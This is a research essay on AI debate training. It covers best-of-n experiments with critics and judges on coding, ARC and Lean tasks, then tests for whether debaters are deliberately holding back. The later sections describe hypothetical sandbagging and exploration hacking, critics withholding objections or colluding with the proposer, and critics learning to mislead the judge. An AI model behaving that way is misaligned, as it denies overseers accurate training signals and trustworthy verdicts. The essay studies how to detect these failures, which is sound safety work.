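Debate training takes a lot of resources, and when a run goes badly it is hard to tell whether the debate rules or the training settings were at fault. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, therefore kept the model's weights fixed and used best-of-n sampling to imitate what training might do to each debater. Adding a critic generally made the selected answers more accurate. Making the critic stronger had no measurable effect on average, but the test was too small to rule out a useful effect.

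### Fifty solutions and fifty critiques of each

For each question, the model writes 50 solutions, then 50 critiques of each solution. In the longest version, it also writes 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge reads every branch of this tree and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The branch's score is the probability the judge gave to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A full tree takes about 52,500 calls to the debater model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, that costs about $500 per question, plus about $3 for the judge.

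Selection works backwards from the end of the debate. The proposer favours the rebuttals with the highest scores. The critic favours the critiques that keep the score low even after those rebuttals. The proposer then favours the solutions that score highest after those critiques and rebuttals.

Each choice uses the same formula. Suppose best-of-n draws n items at random from a pool of N, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the best score. If the worst item has rank 1 and the best has rank N, the probability of keeping the item with rank r is

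(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below it. With 50 solutions and n = 10, the best solution has an 18% chance of being selected, and there is an 89% chance that the selected solution is one of the top ten. Researchers can use one pool to calculate the result for many values of n, and can set a separate value, m, for the critic.

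Here is a made-up tree with three solutions, of which only A is correct, and two critiques of each:

| Solution | Score after critique 1 | Score after critique 2 | Value against ordinary critic | Value against best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.650 | 0.625 |
| B (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| C (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.300 | 0.250 |

An ordinary critic is equally likely to use either critique, so a solution's value is the average of its two scores. A best-of-2 critic uses the more damaging critique three quarters of the time. B is then worth 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.60, which puts it below A.

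If the proposer also uses best-of-2, it submits the top solution with probability 5/9, the second with 3/9 and the last with 1/9. Its accuracy is 33% against the ordinary critic, which leaves B on top, and 56% against the stronger one. With best-of-10, its accuracy is 2% against the ordinary critic and 98% against the stronger one. A critic affects accuracy only by changing the order of the solutions, and the order matters more as the proposer chooses from more samples.

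### Programs, puzzles and proofs

Arcadia Alignment ran this procedure on 28 questions from three sources. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems with hidden tests. In ARC-AGI-1, the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. miniF2F-Lean consists of theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in one to four of eight attempts, so there was room for improvement and usually a correct solution to find. They switched off Sonnet's reasoning to save money. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open-weight model.

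Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy on the ARC puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, however, the proposer convinced the judge more often while its accuracy fell. Training without a critic at DeepMind produced the same overfitting to the judge.

Adding an ordinary critic reduced this overfitting on LiveCodeBench and Lean, where the proposer won less often and its accuracy rose. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC, but on Lean it lowered accuracy and increased the proposer's win rate. This may be because the judge couldn't run the proof checker. If a proposer insists that a lemma exists in the library, a judge that can't look it up may believe the last confident claim it reads.

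Debate also adds text, so some of the improvement might come from the additional computation. To test this, the researchers gave the proposer extra space to think before answering, equal in length to the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC, but the extra thinking did better on Lean, probably because a long proof benefits more from uninterrupted work than from a critic's comments.

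The general pattern was similar with other debaters and judges, and on 30 randomly chosen questions that Sonnet sometimes solved. On LiveCodeBench, letting the judge reason before giving its verdict made selection without a critic more accurate but changed little else.

### Why did a stronger critic not help?

Replacing the ordinary critic with a best-of-10 critic made almost no difference to average accuracy in any of the three domains. Optimising the rebuttals made little difference either. The best-of-10 critic must have earned more reward, because the procedure selects critiques that lower the proposer's score. The ordinary critic was therefore earning less reward than it could have, but increasing that reward rarely changed which solutions ranked highest.

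One explanation is that an ordinary critic's critiques are already enough to rank the answers correctly in most cases. In the small tree, suppose the critiques of B had given it scores of 0.70 and 0.30. B's average would be 0.50, A would already be on top, and a stronger critic could not improve the order. It might only lower every score, as a critic does when it adds capital letters to each objection.

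A follow-up analysis in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's write-up supports this explanation. It found that additional critiques helped mainly because averaging over them gave a steadier score for each solution. Selecting the most damaging critiques added little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. The "ordinary critic" in these experiments already benefits from averaging, since its score is the average over all 50 critiques. A single critique from the same model would probably help less.

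The averages hide large differences between questions, however. A stronger critic improved accuracy on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, where the model was just able to find an input that made the program fail. On another question, even the strongest critique contained no such input, and optimising the critic reduced accuracy.

One of the five questions asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. The proposer's program used the formula NM(NM + N − 1), which gives the right answer, 20, for the sample case N = M = 2 but is wrong in general. A weak critique tried N = 2 and M = 1, calculated 6 steps, and concluded that the formula was right for that case. The judge scored the solution 0.59. A stronger critique tried the same case, calculated 4 steps, and claimed that this disproved the formula, and the judge's score fell to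 0.

The correct answer for that case is 5. The first step reaches one end of a three-point path, and a random walk from there to the other end takes 4 steps on average. The formula is therefore wrong, as the stronger critique claimed, but both critiques had miscalculated. Selection favoured the mistake that disagreed with the formula. It could also favour a mistake that disagrees with a correct solution, and a judge that doesn't check the arithmetic would then reject that solution.

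### Could the test have detected an improvement?

The other explanation is that a stronger critic does help, but the test had too few questions to show it. If the effect of a stronger critic has a standard deviation of 15 points across questions, the 95% interval for its average effect is about ±9 points for the ten LiveCodeBench questions and nearly ±6 for all 28 questions. The critic's whole contribution to peak accuracy in DeepMind's training runs was only 2.1 points.

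Under the same assumption, an 80% chance of detecting a 2.1-point effect would require about 400 questions, which would cost about $200,000 with rebuttals. Testing the critic alone, without rebuttals, needs only about 2,550 debater calls per tree, so a test of that size would be affordable, at closer to $10,000.

Stronger selection also makes the estimates noisier. A best-of-10 critic puts most of its weight on a few critiques, so a pool of 50 critiques gives about as much information as ten equally weighted ones. On LiveCodeBench with rebuttals, a stronger critic seemed to help when selection on the proposer was also strong, but Arcadia Alignment could not distinguish the improvement from sampling noise.

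The proposer may also have been under too little selection pressure. A stronger critic is most useful once the proposer has learned to get past the ordinary one, and the researchers did not reach a clear point where further selection stopped improving accuracy. In some cases, the proposer with an ordinary critic and a rebuttal already scored close to the maximum, which left little for a stronger critic to add.

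Switching off reasoning also handicapped the critic. It had to start listing flaws before it could check whether they were real, and it often withdrew several before finding a genuine one, which gave the judge good reason to distrust it. A critic that reasons privately might be much better even without best-of-n selection, or it might produce a few excellent critiques that selection could pick out. The experiment doesn't show which would happen.

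The results on individual questions strongly suggest that critic strength sometimes matters, but they are consistent with a small benefit, no benefit, or a small harm on average. Arcadia Alignment likewise says that its results do not settle whether optimising the critic is useful.

### Does best-of-n resemble training?

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used best-of-n sampling, among other methods, to make debaters more persuasive. Pairs of models defended assigned answers to questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. With best-of-16 debaters, an AI judge reached 76% accuracy, compared with 48% without help. When only one model argued for an assigned answer, more optimisation made the judge less accurate.

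Studies that trained debaters on the same kind of task have not consistently found the same result. *Inference-only debate experiments using math problems* reports that Radhakrishnan (2023) varied the debaters' skill with reinforcement learning and found no improvement in the judge's accuracy. Those debates had only one turn, which may explain the difference. A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported that training debaters on preferences between their own speeches raised judge accuracy by 4 points.

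The best evidence that sampling resembles training comes from outside debate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimised a language model against an imperfect reward model, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. A larger reward model supplied the "true" reward. They measured how far each method had moved the model's outputs from their original distribution by the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is

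KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes this expression as an upper bound. It grows slowly: 1.4 for n = 10, 2.0 for n = 20 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d = √KL, the true reward followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β take different values for each method. In both cases the true reward rises at first and later falls, as the model increasingly exploits the reward model's errors.

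Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same point, so comparing the two at equal KL is misleading. When they instead plotted the true reward against the imperfect one, the two methods produced similar curves. This similarity is the basis for using best-of-n to predict how a debater's accuracy will change as its win rate rises. However, reinforcement learning initially gained less true reward for the same increase in imperfect reward, and later reached a higher peak.

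*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) reports a newer scaling law that fitted both best-of-n and policy tilting, which shifts probability towards outputs with higher reward. Performance grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation adds little because the reward model contains no more information to use.

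Both studies optimised a single model against a fixed scorer. In debate training, the critic helps determine the proposer's reward and changes as the proposer does. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that the comparison is less straightforward with two players.

### What sampling misses

Best-of-n sampling is unlikely to find behaviour that the model almost never shows. Suppose one critique in 10,000 uses an unusually effective argument. A pool of 50 critiques has only a 0.5% chance of containing it. A training run with 50,000 critiques would contain about five at the original rate, and each one that earned a high reward would make the argument more common, so training could then build on it.

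The wording of the prompts narrows the search further. Arcadia Alignment told its critics never to concede. The critic that Wells and colleagues trained learned to agree first and attack last. A critic that obeys Arcadia's instructions would not try this, however many critiques the researchers sampled.

Best-of-n also treats each question separately, so a proposer that fools the judge with a phrase on one question is no more likely to use it on the next. Training does reinforce such tricks, and in DeepMind's runs without a critic, invented comments spread to nearly all solutions.

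This may help explain why an untrained critic was enough in the sampling experiments but not in DeepMind's preliminary runs. A fixed critic could work well at first and fail once the proposer has learned what the critic overlooks, and best-of-10 would show only the early stage. Kenton and colleagues found that the main benefit of debate appeared during training, which fits this explanation.

Sampling can also miss ways that a trained critic does harm. Accuracy did not collapse in the sampling experiments the way it did when Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, even though Arcadia's prompts allowed critiques of up to three paragraphs.

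Arcadia Alignment argues that success with best-of-n is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning to succeed with the same rules and tasks. The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported, but I doubt that it is necessary, because training can teach a critic to calculate counterexamples that it rarely gets right beforehand. Rules that fail under sampling might therefore succeed under training. Best-of-n is better suited to finding rules that fail quickly than to ruling out a benefit from a trained critic.

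### How much room do debaters have left?

Best-of-n sampling generally increased the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points, so debaters that are only prompted are far from the best they can do against a given judge. Khan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by reading debates that human judges got wrong. These errors most often happened because the debater defending the correct answer argued weakly, usually after choosing poor quotations.

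None of these models had been trained by debate, so their results show how much room debate training has to improve a model, but not how much room remains after that training. The accuracy gains are also limited to questions that the model sometimes solved, since best-of-n can't select a correct solution that the model didn't sample.

The same procedure could measure the elicitation gap that remains in a trained debater. Researchers could freeze a set of solutions from DeepMind's final checkpoint, sample 50 critiques of each, and compare a best-of-10 critic with an ordinary one. If the stronger critic won 8 percentage points more often, the trained critic would be earning at least 0.08 less reward per debate than it could, provided that we allow it ten times the sampling and access to the judge. The researchers should score the selected critiques with fresh votes, because some will have done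 well in their first eight votes by luck.

A large increase would show that the trained critic can already produce better arguments than it usually submits. A small increase would be much less informative, because 50 samples are unlikely to include an argument that the critic almost never makes.

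## When does a gap mean that debaters are holding back?

A debater holds back if it could make an argument that would earn it more reward and doesn't make it. The debater must have the ability, and the judge must be willing to reward it. An elicitation gap establishes neither. The 2.6 points between debate training and RLVR at DeepMind could have any of seven causes, or several at once:

| Cause of the gap | Pattern it predicts | Test |
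|---|---|---|
| The judge can't reward the missing skill | Debaters already earn nearly all the reward they can get from this judge | Use a stronger judge and change nothing else |
| Each role gets fewer or smaller updates | Accuracy is still rising when training stops, or a bigger batch raises the plateau | Train for longer, with a full batch for each role |
| The roles interfere in shared weights | A role improves once the other stops training | Give each role its own weights but the same number of updates |
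| Word limits block good arguments | The critic finds errors in private that it can't explain in the space it has | Loosen the limit, with a judge that doesn't favour long answers |
| Training stopped at a poor local optimum | Different runs settle on different strategies with different rewards | Restart with new seeds, or demonstrate a better strategy and resume training |
| The comparison method taught something new | The debate-trained model catches up slowly, topic by topic | Fine-tune the debate-trained weights on very few examples |
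| The model underperforms on purpose | Scores recover quickly across topics, or change with details that shouldn't matter | Fine-tune on very few examples, then describe the same task in different ways |

### Ruling out the ordinary causes

Of the possible causes of a gap, the judge is the easiest to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate on code and logic problems helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can measure this ability in both the critic and the judge, on the same solutions, before concluding that the debaters are holding back. If the critic is no better than the judge, debate has little to add, and a gap is likely even if the debaters are making a full effort.

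A judge that can do the mathematics itself will improve the proposer even if the critic contributes nothing. So if replacing the judge closes the gap, the proposer was probably responding to its reward all along, but the critic may still be withholding objections.

A test that gives the proposer and critic separate weights would normally also give each role a full batch, so an improvement could come from either change. Another test uses less compute. It continues training from the final debate checkpoint in two runs, the first on the proposer's turns alone and the second on both roles, with the same number of proposer updates in each. If accuracy rises only in the first run, the critic's updates were interfering with the proposer's training.

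Kenton and colleagues found similar accuracy with word limits of 50, 100 and 150, but much longer critiques might still help. To check whether the limit makes critics leave out good arguments, researchers could read the critic's private reasoning and count the real errors it found but didn't mention.

A poor local optimum is harder to tell from deliberate underperformance, because the reward levels off in both cases. According to Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, a model can easily resist reinforcement learning when it can already identify an action that would earn more reward and that action is so unlike its usual behaviour that random variation won't produce it.

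A critic that has detected that the test questions leaked into the training data meets both conditions. It can omit the leak from every critique, and random changes in wording won't reveal it. Deliberately failing at algebra is harder for a proposer, because some of its attempts may be correct by accident, and training will reinforce those. This may partly explain why DeepMind's training overrode the prompt to give wrong answers.

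The speed of recovery is evidence about whether a debater is holding back, because a debater stuck at a local optimum for ordinary reasons doesn't know the better argument and would have to learn it.

### Quick and slow recovery

Suppose a debate-trained critic identifies the real error in 40 of 100 wrong geometry solutions. Researchers fine-tune it on 30 good critiques of algebra solutions, and it then identifies the error in 62. Fine-tuning it on another 3,000 critiques, this time of geometry solutions, raises the number only to 65. The critic can't have learned much geometry from 30 algebra critiques, so it must already have had most of the ability it now uses.

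Now suppose that the critic names 41 errors after the 30 algebra critiques, 48 after 300 geometry critiques and 63 after 3,000. Its score rises only with more geometry critiques, which suggests that the critic is learning.

The examples also limit what fine-tuning can reveal. According to Redwood Research, fine-tuning on good examples brings out a model's ability only up to the level of the examples or the level the model can imitate, whichever is lower. A critic that reaches human level after training on human critiques may therefore be able to find errors that no human would. A critic may also imitate people badly but still be able to find the same errors as they do in its own way.

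Quick recovery shows that the critic had an ability it wasn't using, but doesn't explain why. DeepMind's critic learned to nitpick because nitpicking sometimes won votes. A critic like that might return to careful checking after 30 examples even if it had never concealed anything. Researchers should show the new critiques to the original judge. If they win more often than the old ones, the critic could have earned more reward by using the ability and didn't. Otherwise, the judge's votes gave the critic no incentive to use it.

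Slow recovery doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance either. Redwood Research distinguishes a model that hides an ability from one that avoids acquiring it. Suppose a critic doesn't know which of ten plausible ways to attack a proof works best. It could pick one and always use it, so that training never tests the others. This critic has no hidden skill for 30 examples to bring out, so teaching it takes as long as teaching an honest beginner.

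Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* suggests changing information that shouldn't matter to the task, for example by describing the same research as safety work in one prompt and as capabilities work in another. A large change in performance would be a warning sign that the model is holding back on purpose, as would an unusually low score on one task compared with similar ones.

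### Six kinds of evidence against exploration hacking

Buhl and colleagues propose six ways to support the claim that debaters aren't passing up large rewards from strategies they haven't tried. They strongly expect that new methods for looking inside models will be necessary, and two of the six are of this kind.

One method uses interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to build a formal explanation of why training levelled off, which would indicate whether the debaters had reached equilibrium or had failed to explore. The other looks for structure in the weights that suggests a little more training data would have a large effect on reward. Pfau described a related idea in his talk, which is to change the weights slightly in well-chosen directions and see whether performance that appears to have converged remains stable. If a small change would greatly increase a debater's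 reward, the debater probably has more to learn. Both methods are still research ideas.

Another proposal is to train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. This predictor could learn from earlier training runs, where researchers know how the reward later changed. But if the debaters in those runs had also avoided certain arguments, the predictor would learn to expect little gain from exploring beyond similar plateaus.

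Researchers could also build debaters that hold back by design, then check whether a given training technique makes them stop. If the technique works on a wide range of such debaters, exploration hacking becomes a less likely explanation for a plateau in a real debater. Brown, Kirch and colleagues set out to build debaters that persistently underperform only on some topics, with one experiment meant to isolate the effect of the judge. Researchers could also use such debaters to measure how often the tests in the table give the wrong answer, because they would know the true cause of the gap.

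The remaining two proposals, sampling from a trusted model and training one debater against a frozen opponent, need no new science.

### Best-of-n from a trusted model

A trusted model is one that the company is confident won't underperform on purpose, usually because it is too weak to plan to do so. Buhl and colleagues suggest using best-of-n sampling to measure how much this model gains from more attempts, then using that gain to estimate the minimum that training should achieve.

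For example, suppose the trusted model critiques a fixed set of the proposer's solutions. It wins 25% of the debates with one critique per solution, 33% with the best of 8, and 38% with the best of 64. Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded outputs more common, so a trained critic should eventually produce on its first attempt much of what the trusted model finds in 64 attempts. If the debate-trained critic is the stronger model and has had plenty of training, we would expect it to win at least about 38%.

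Suppose it wins only 30%. A weaker model has found arguments that beat the same solutions in front of the same judge, so the debate-trained critic is missing at least 8 points of reward that some critic can earn. This gap is evidence of holding back only if the debate-trained critic can make those arguments too, which researchers can test by fine-tuning it on a few of them.

If the critic wins 45% instead, it has passed, but only against a low standard. The arguments that matter most for safety are ones the trusted model would never find, and a critic could withhold all of them and still win 45%.

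The 38% isn't a strict lower bound, either. Training may fail to reach it for ordinary reasons, such as too few updates. The judge also chooses the winning critiques, so some of the 64 may win by bluffing. A critic that doesn't bluff would then appear to underperform. Researchers with an answer key can set the standard using only critiques that name a real error.

The same samples can be used for training. Redwood Research suggests training the untrusted model to reproduce the trusted model's best outputs. When those outputs are better than the untrusted model's own, this training works against whatever was keeping its performance down. The model may then explore more and find still better arguments, which training would also reinforce. But it may learn to recognise the kind of question on which it gets this training and perform well only on those questions.

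### Training the critic against a frozen proposer

In Buhl and colleagues' last proposal, researchers stop updating the proposer and keep training the critic against it with reinforcement learning. If the proposer's reward doesn't fall much, they would count this as evidence that the proposer wasn't exploration hacking. The test gives more evidence about the critic, and it supports a narrower conclusion about the proposer.

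DeepMind's critic with the answer key doesn't count as a trial of this test, because it wasn't debate-trained and its reward depended on the correct label.

Suppose the critic wins 40% of debates when joint training ends and 42% after a long period of extra training. If the rise is real, the critic was missing at least 0.02 of reward per debate when joint training ended. But the rise might be noise. Even if both versions of the critic attack the same 1,000 saved solutions and their results differ on 10% of them, the 95% interval for the rise is about ±2 points.

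We would expect a small rise from a critic near full strength, not necessarily zero. A commenter on UK AISI's online version of the sketch expects debaters to keep improving indefinitely with more reinforcement learning, so every run would end with some reward left to gain. The commenter argues that somebody has to decide how close to optimal a debater must be to bring out the model's existing knowledge.

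The result gives no sign that the proposer's wins depend on the critic holding back, though this training may not have been enough to reveal it. This is useful evidence against one kind of collusion, in which the proposer leaves a flaw in its solution and the critic deliberately doesn't point it out. Retraining the critic to win should end that collusion and lower the proposer's reward.

But the result doesn't show that the proposer is trying. Suppose the proposer gets 40 of 100 answers wrong, though it could have gotten 25 of those right, and the critic wins exactly those 40 debates. Extra training can hardly raise the critic's win rate, because it already wins every debate over a wrong answer, yet the proposer may be giving up as much as 0.25 in reward per debate. In the extreme case, a proposer that loses every debate on purpose passes the test, because its reward can't fall.

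Detecting this requires the reverse test, in which the critic stays frozen and the proposer trains. If the proposer's reward rises from 0.60 to 0.80, its original reward was at least 0.20 below what it could have earned against that critic. A claim that both debaters are near equilibrium needs both tests.

**From 40% to 60%.** Now the critic was missing at least 0.20 per debate, so the original run did not end near an equilibrium. What the critic learned matters as much as how much it gained. Suppose 55 of the proposer's 100 solutions are correct and 45 are wrong. Here are two ways to reach 60 wins:

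| | Wins over wrong solutions | Wins over correct solutions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 25 of 45 | 15 of 55 | 40 |
| After learning to find errors | 43 of 45 | 17 of 55 | 60 |
| After learning to mislead the judge | 27 of 45 | 33 of 55 | 60 |

Without an answer key, the company can't tell whether the critic learned to find errors or to mislead the judge. If it learned to find errors, the earlier critic was letting through 18 wrong answers that it could have learned to catch, which is the most important failure for the safety case to rule out. If it learned to mislead the judge, the earlier critic was missing out on reward that it shouldn't earn, and the company needs to improve the judge before it strengthens the critic.

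Neither case shows that the earlier critic held back. The extra training gives the critic a full batch and an opponent that doesn't change, so it may have improved just because it got enough practice. It may also have found a quirk in this one proposer that the proposer would soon have corrected if it were still learning. Researchers can check how fast the win rate rose. A jump to 58% within a few dozen updates suggests that the critic already had the ability, whereas a steady climb over thousands of updates suggests that it was learning.

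The fall in the proposer's reward from 0.60 to 0.40 shows that a better critic can beat this proposer, but not that the proposer could have argued better. An honest proposer doing its best would lose the same reward if its critic had been weak and then improved. Under the sketch's reading, though, the fall would be grounds for suspecting the proposer of holding back.

### If the critic resists the extra training too

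The frozen-opponent test uses reinforcement learning to look for a failure of reinforcement learning, so it can miss that failure. If the critic keeps avoiding its best arguments during the test, its win rate might rise only from 40% to 42%, the same result we could see from a critic that was already arguing as well as it can.

Some models trained to resist reinforcement learning keep their scores low, but Jang, Falck and colleagues (*Exploration Hacking*, 2026) restored their ability with about 10 to 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning on good examples. A flat result in the frozen-opponent test is therefore much more convincing evidence that debaters are not holding back if fine-tuning on good critiques also fails to raise the win rate.

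Redwood Research recommends training critics heavily on flaws that people have planted or already know about, since a critic loses reward if it doesn't report them. This training doesn't directly cover flaws that no human would have noticed, but it might still lead critics to report some of them. If a critic misclassifies a planted flaw as one that only a machine could find and doesn't report it, training pushes the critic to report flaws of that kind, and the effect may spread to other flaws.

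Another option is to train several different models against the same frozen proposer and teach all of them the best arguments that any of them finds. The models could then keep an argument hidden only if they all avoided it and agreed on exactly where to stop. Training several models also helps with ordinary local optima, because different models are likely to get stuck in different places.

None of these methods covers every case. The commenter on UK AISI's sketch gives the example of a password that the model knows and people can check, but that no amount of random exploration would produce. The commenter argues that getting a model to reveal any such secret is nearly as hard as aligning it, but thinks some cases of exploration hacking are very manageable for a particular model and a particular kind of task.

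### Which patterns justify the inference?

A gap between two separately trained copies of a model doesn't justify concluding that debaters are holding back, however long the gap persists. Nor does a gap that closes with a stronger judge, a bigger batch or thousands of new examples. DeepMind's 2.6-point gap doesn't justify that conclusion either, because one weak judge, half a batch for each role and shared weights are enough to explain it. These ordinary causes could still be masking a critic that withholds objections.

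It is reasonable to infer that debaters are holding back when a few examples on one topic improve the debate-trained model's performance on others, and its new arguments win more often with the original judge and the same frozen opponent. The improvement on other topics shows that the model already had the ability, and the higher win rate shows that using it would have increased its reward in training. For the safety case, this is enough to reject the claim that training reached an equilibrium, whatever the reason the model didn't make these arguments before.

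Concluding that a gap is deliberate requires more evidence. Suppose a critic reports leaked test data in papers about faster chips but not in papers about detecting deception. The same model finds the leaks when researchers ask it to grade the deception papers outside a debate. The judge accepts the objection whenever someone else raises it, and the critic starts raising it after a few examples from the chip papers. A weak judge, a short training run or a tight word limit would be unlikely to produce a difference that depends so closely on the paper's subject.

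## Does a gap measured on checkable tasks carry over to tasks nobody can check?

DeepMind's 2.6-point gap comes from maths problems with known answers, but researchers want to use debate on tasks without known answers. Kenton and colleagues give the examples of summarising long documents or coding agents' logs, doing open-ended research, and weighing competing values. They note that a company with correct answers for such tasks would train on those answers and wouldn't need debate.

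Measuring the gap normally requires an answer key, both to get better answers through RLVR or best-of-n sampling with a perfect selector and to score every version of the model. Some methods can improve a model without a key. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models on labels they had generated themselves. On average, an assistant built this way from Claude 4 Sonnet matched one trained on human labels, though it did worse on maths and code. But researchers still need a way to score answers to find out whether such a method beats debate training on a research question.

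*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a more capable one. They point out that nobody can directly measure how well training carries over to a task without evaluating performance on that task. Any estimate of the elicitation gap on these tasks therefore has to rest on an assumption.

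### Hiding answers that exist

The simplest approach is to use questions with known answers and hide the answers from the debaters and the judge, as DeepMind did. This assumes that debate training would go the same way on questions without known answers.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) gives reasons to doubt assumptions of this kind. It studies methods that train a model without labels, or with labels only for easier questions. The usual test sets make these methods look good because truth is the most noticeable difference between the answers, right and wrong answers are equally common, and every question has an answer.

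The researchers built three test sets, each lacking one of these properties. In one, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem after a fictional character had endorsed one at random. Another contained code that was mostly or entirely harmless, and the third mixed maths with political opinions that have no correct answer. No method did reliably well on any of the three.

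None of these methods was debate, so the result is only a warning about debate. But research questions often have the same difficulties. A judge may favour whichever conclusion agrees with the rest of the field, and some questions have no settled answer. Tests on competition maths can't show how debaters would exploit either problem.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research projects whose results appeared after the model's training data ends. The model would get the notes and code from partway through a project and try to continue it. This is closer to the intended use than a maths problem, but it still leaves out questions that nobody has answered.

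### Asking experts

Another option is to choose tasks that experts can check and non-experts can't. A non-expert or a weak model judges the debates during training, and experts score a small sample of the answers afterwards. The comparison is fair if the experts are right, or at least make the same mistakes when scoring each version of the model.

Experts may not treat the versions equally, though. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. If debate training does this too, experts will overrate the debate-trained model and the measured gap will be too small.

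Expert time is also scarce. If two models get different results on 10% of questions, having experts score both on 100 questions gives a 95% interval of about ±6 points for the gap between them, a margin more than twice as large as DeepMind's gap.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) combines a few full labels with many cheaper ones that only rule out one answer. A specialist can often rule out an answer without knowing the right one. Suppose each question has four options and the specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When a model answers wrongly, there is a one-in-three chance that it picked the ruled-out option. If it picks that option on 8% of questions, it is wrong on about 24%. Researchers would need between three and four times as many of these labels to match the precision of full ones. The calculation also needs a fixed list of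 options, which a research paper doesn't have.

### Extrapolating from easier tasks

Researchers could also measure the gap on tasks that take longer and longer to check. If the gap were 2 points when an expert needs five minutes to check each answer, 4 points at an hour and 6 points at twelve hours, it would grow by 2 points with each twelvefold increase in checking time. Extending that trend would give a gap of 8 points for work that takes 144 hours to check.

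This assumes that the trend continues beyond the last task anyone can check. It also assumes that the difficulty of checking causes the trend. Problems that are harder to check are usually harder to solve, and the gap might widen for that reason alone. DeepMind's runs with a full-strength and a weakened judge avoid this confusion by keeping the problems the same, but two judges are too few to establish a trend.

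*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tentatively suggests that debate helps most when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. If so, the gap could stay small while the judge can follow the arguments, then grow quickly once the judge no longer can.

### Comparing reward instead of accuracy

Debate reward needs no answer key, so a company can always measure it, for example by running the frozen-opponent tests on real research questions. But the company can't conclude anything about wrong answers from the results without assuming that the judge's verdicts follow the truth, and that assumption failed in DeepMind's runs without a critic.

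Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that reward could be more informative in prover-estimator debate. If the proposer can't support its answers with enough evidence and claims it knows to be true, its average reward at equilibrium falls below a known threshold. A high reward would then show that training had worked. But this assumes that the debaters have reached equilibrium, and a proposer can also earn a high reward because its critic is holding back.

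Even a few wrong verdicts from the judge might cause many mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debaters who must learn from the judge's verdicts which arguments it will accept. For some problems, the debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts can raise that to a number proportional to d × k. If d is 10 and k is 100, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labels, 100 wrong labels would lead to little more than 100 mistakes when k is large compared with the difficulty of the problem. These are worst cases, and real tasks may lead to fewer mistakes.

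Lechner and colleagues also recommend training debaters to minimise regret (how much worse they did than they could have done) rather than the number of debates they lose. Foregone reward is a measure of regret, so it is a better basis for comparison than the win rate.

### When does a critic help the judge?

Elasky and colleagues tested how much a critic improves a weaker judge's verdicts on programming problems and logic puzzles. A stronger model wrote a solution and argued for it, and a critic based on the same model chose whether to agree. The judge then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison setup, called consultancy, the judge heard the stronger model argue without a critic.

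The researchers scored the judge's labels with macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything gets a low score. They also reviewed the judge's correct verdicts to see how often it had worked through the problem for itself:

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked the work (without critic → with critic) |
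|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the top three pairings, though the improvement in the first pairing shrank to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. The changes in the bottom two could be due to chance.

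The two groups differed in how much better the critic was than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at this than a judge that saw only the solution, and the judge's score rose to within 3 points of the critic's. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judges tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. All the debater models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this didn't predict where debate would help.

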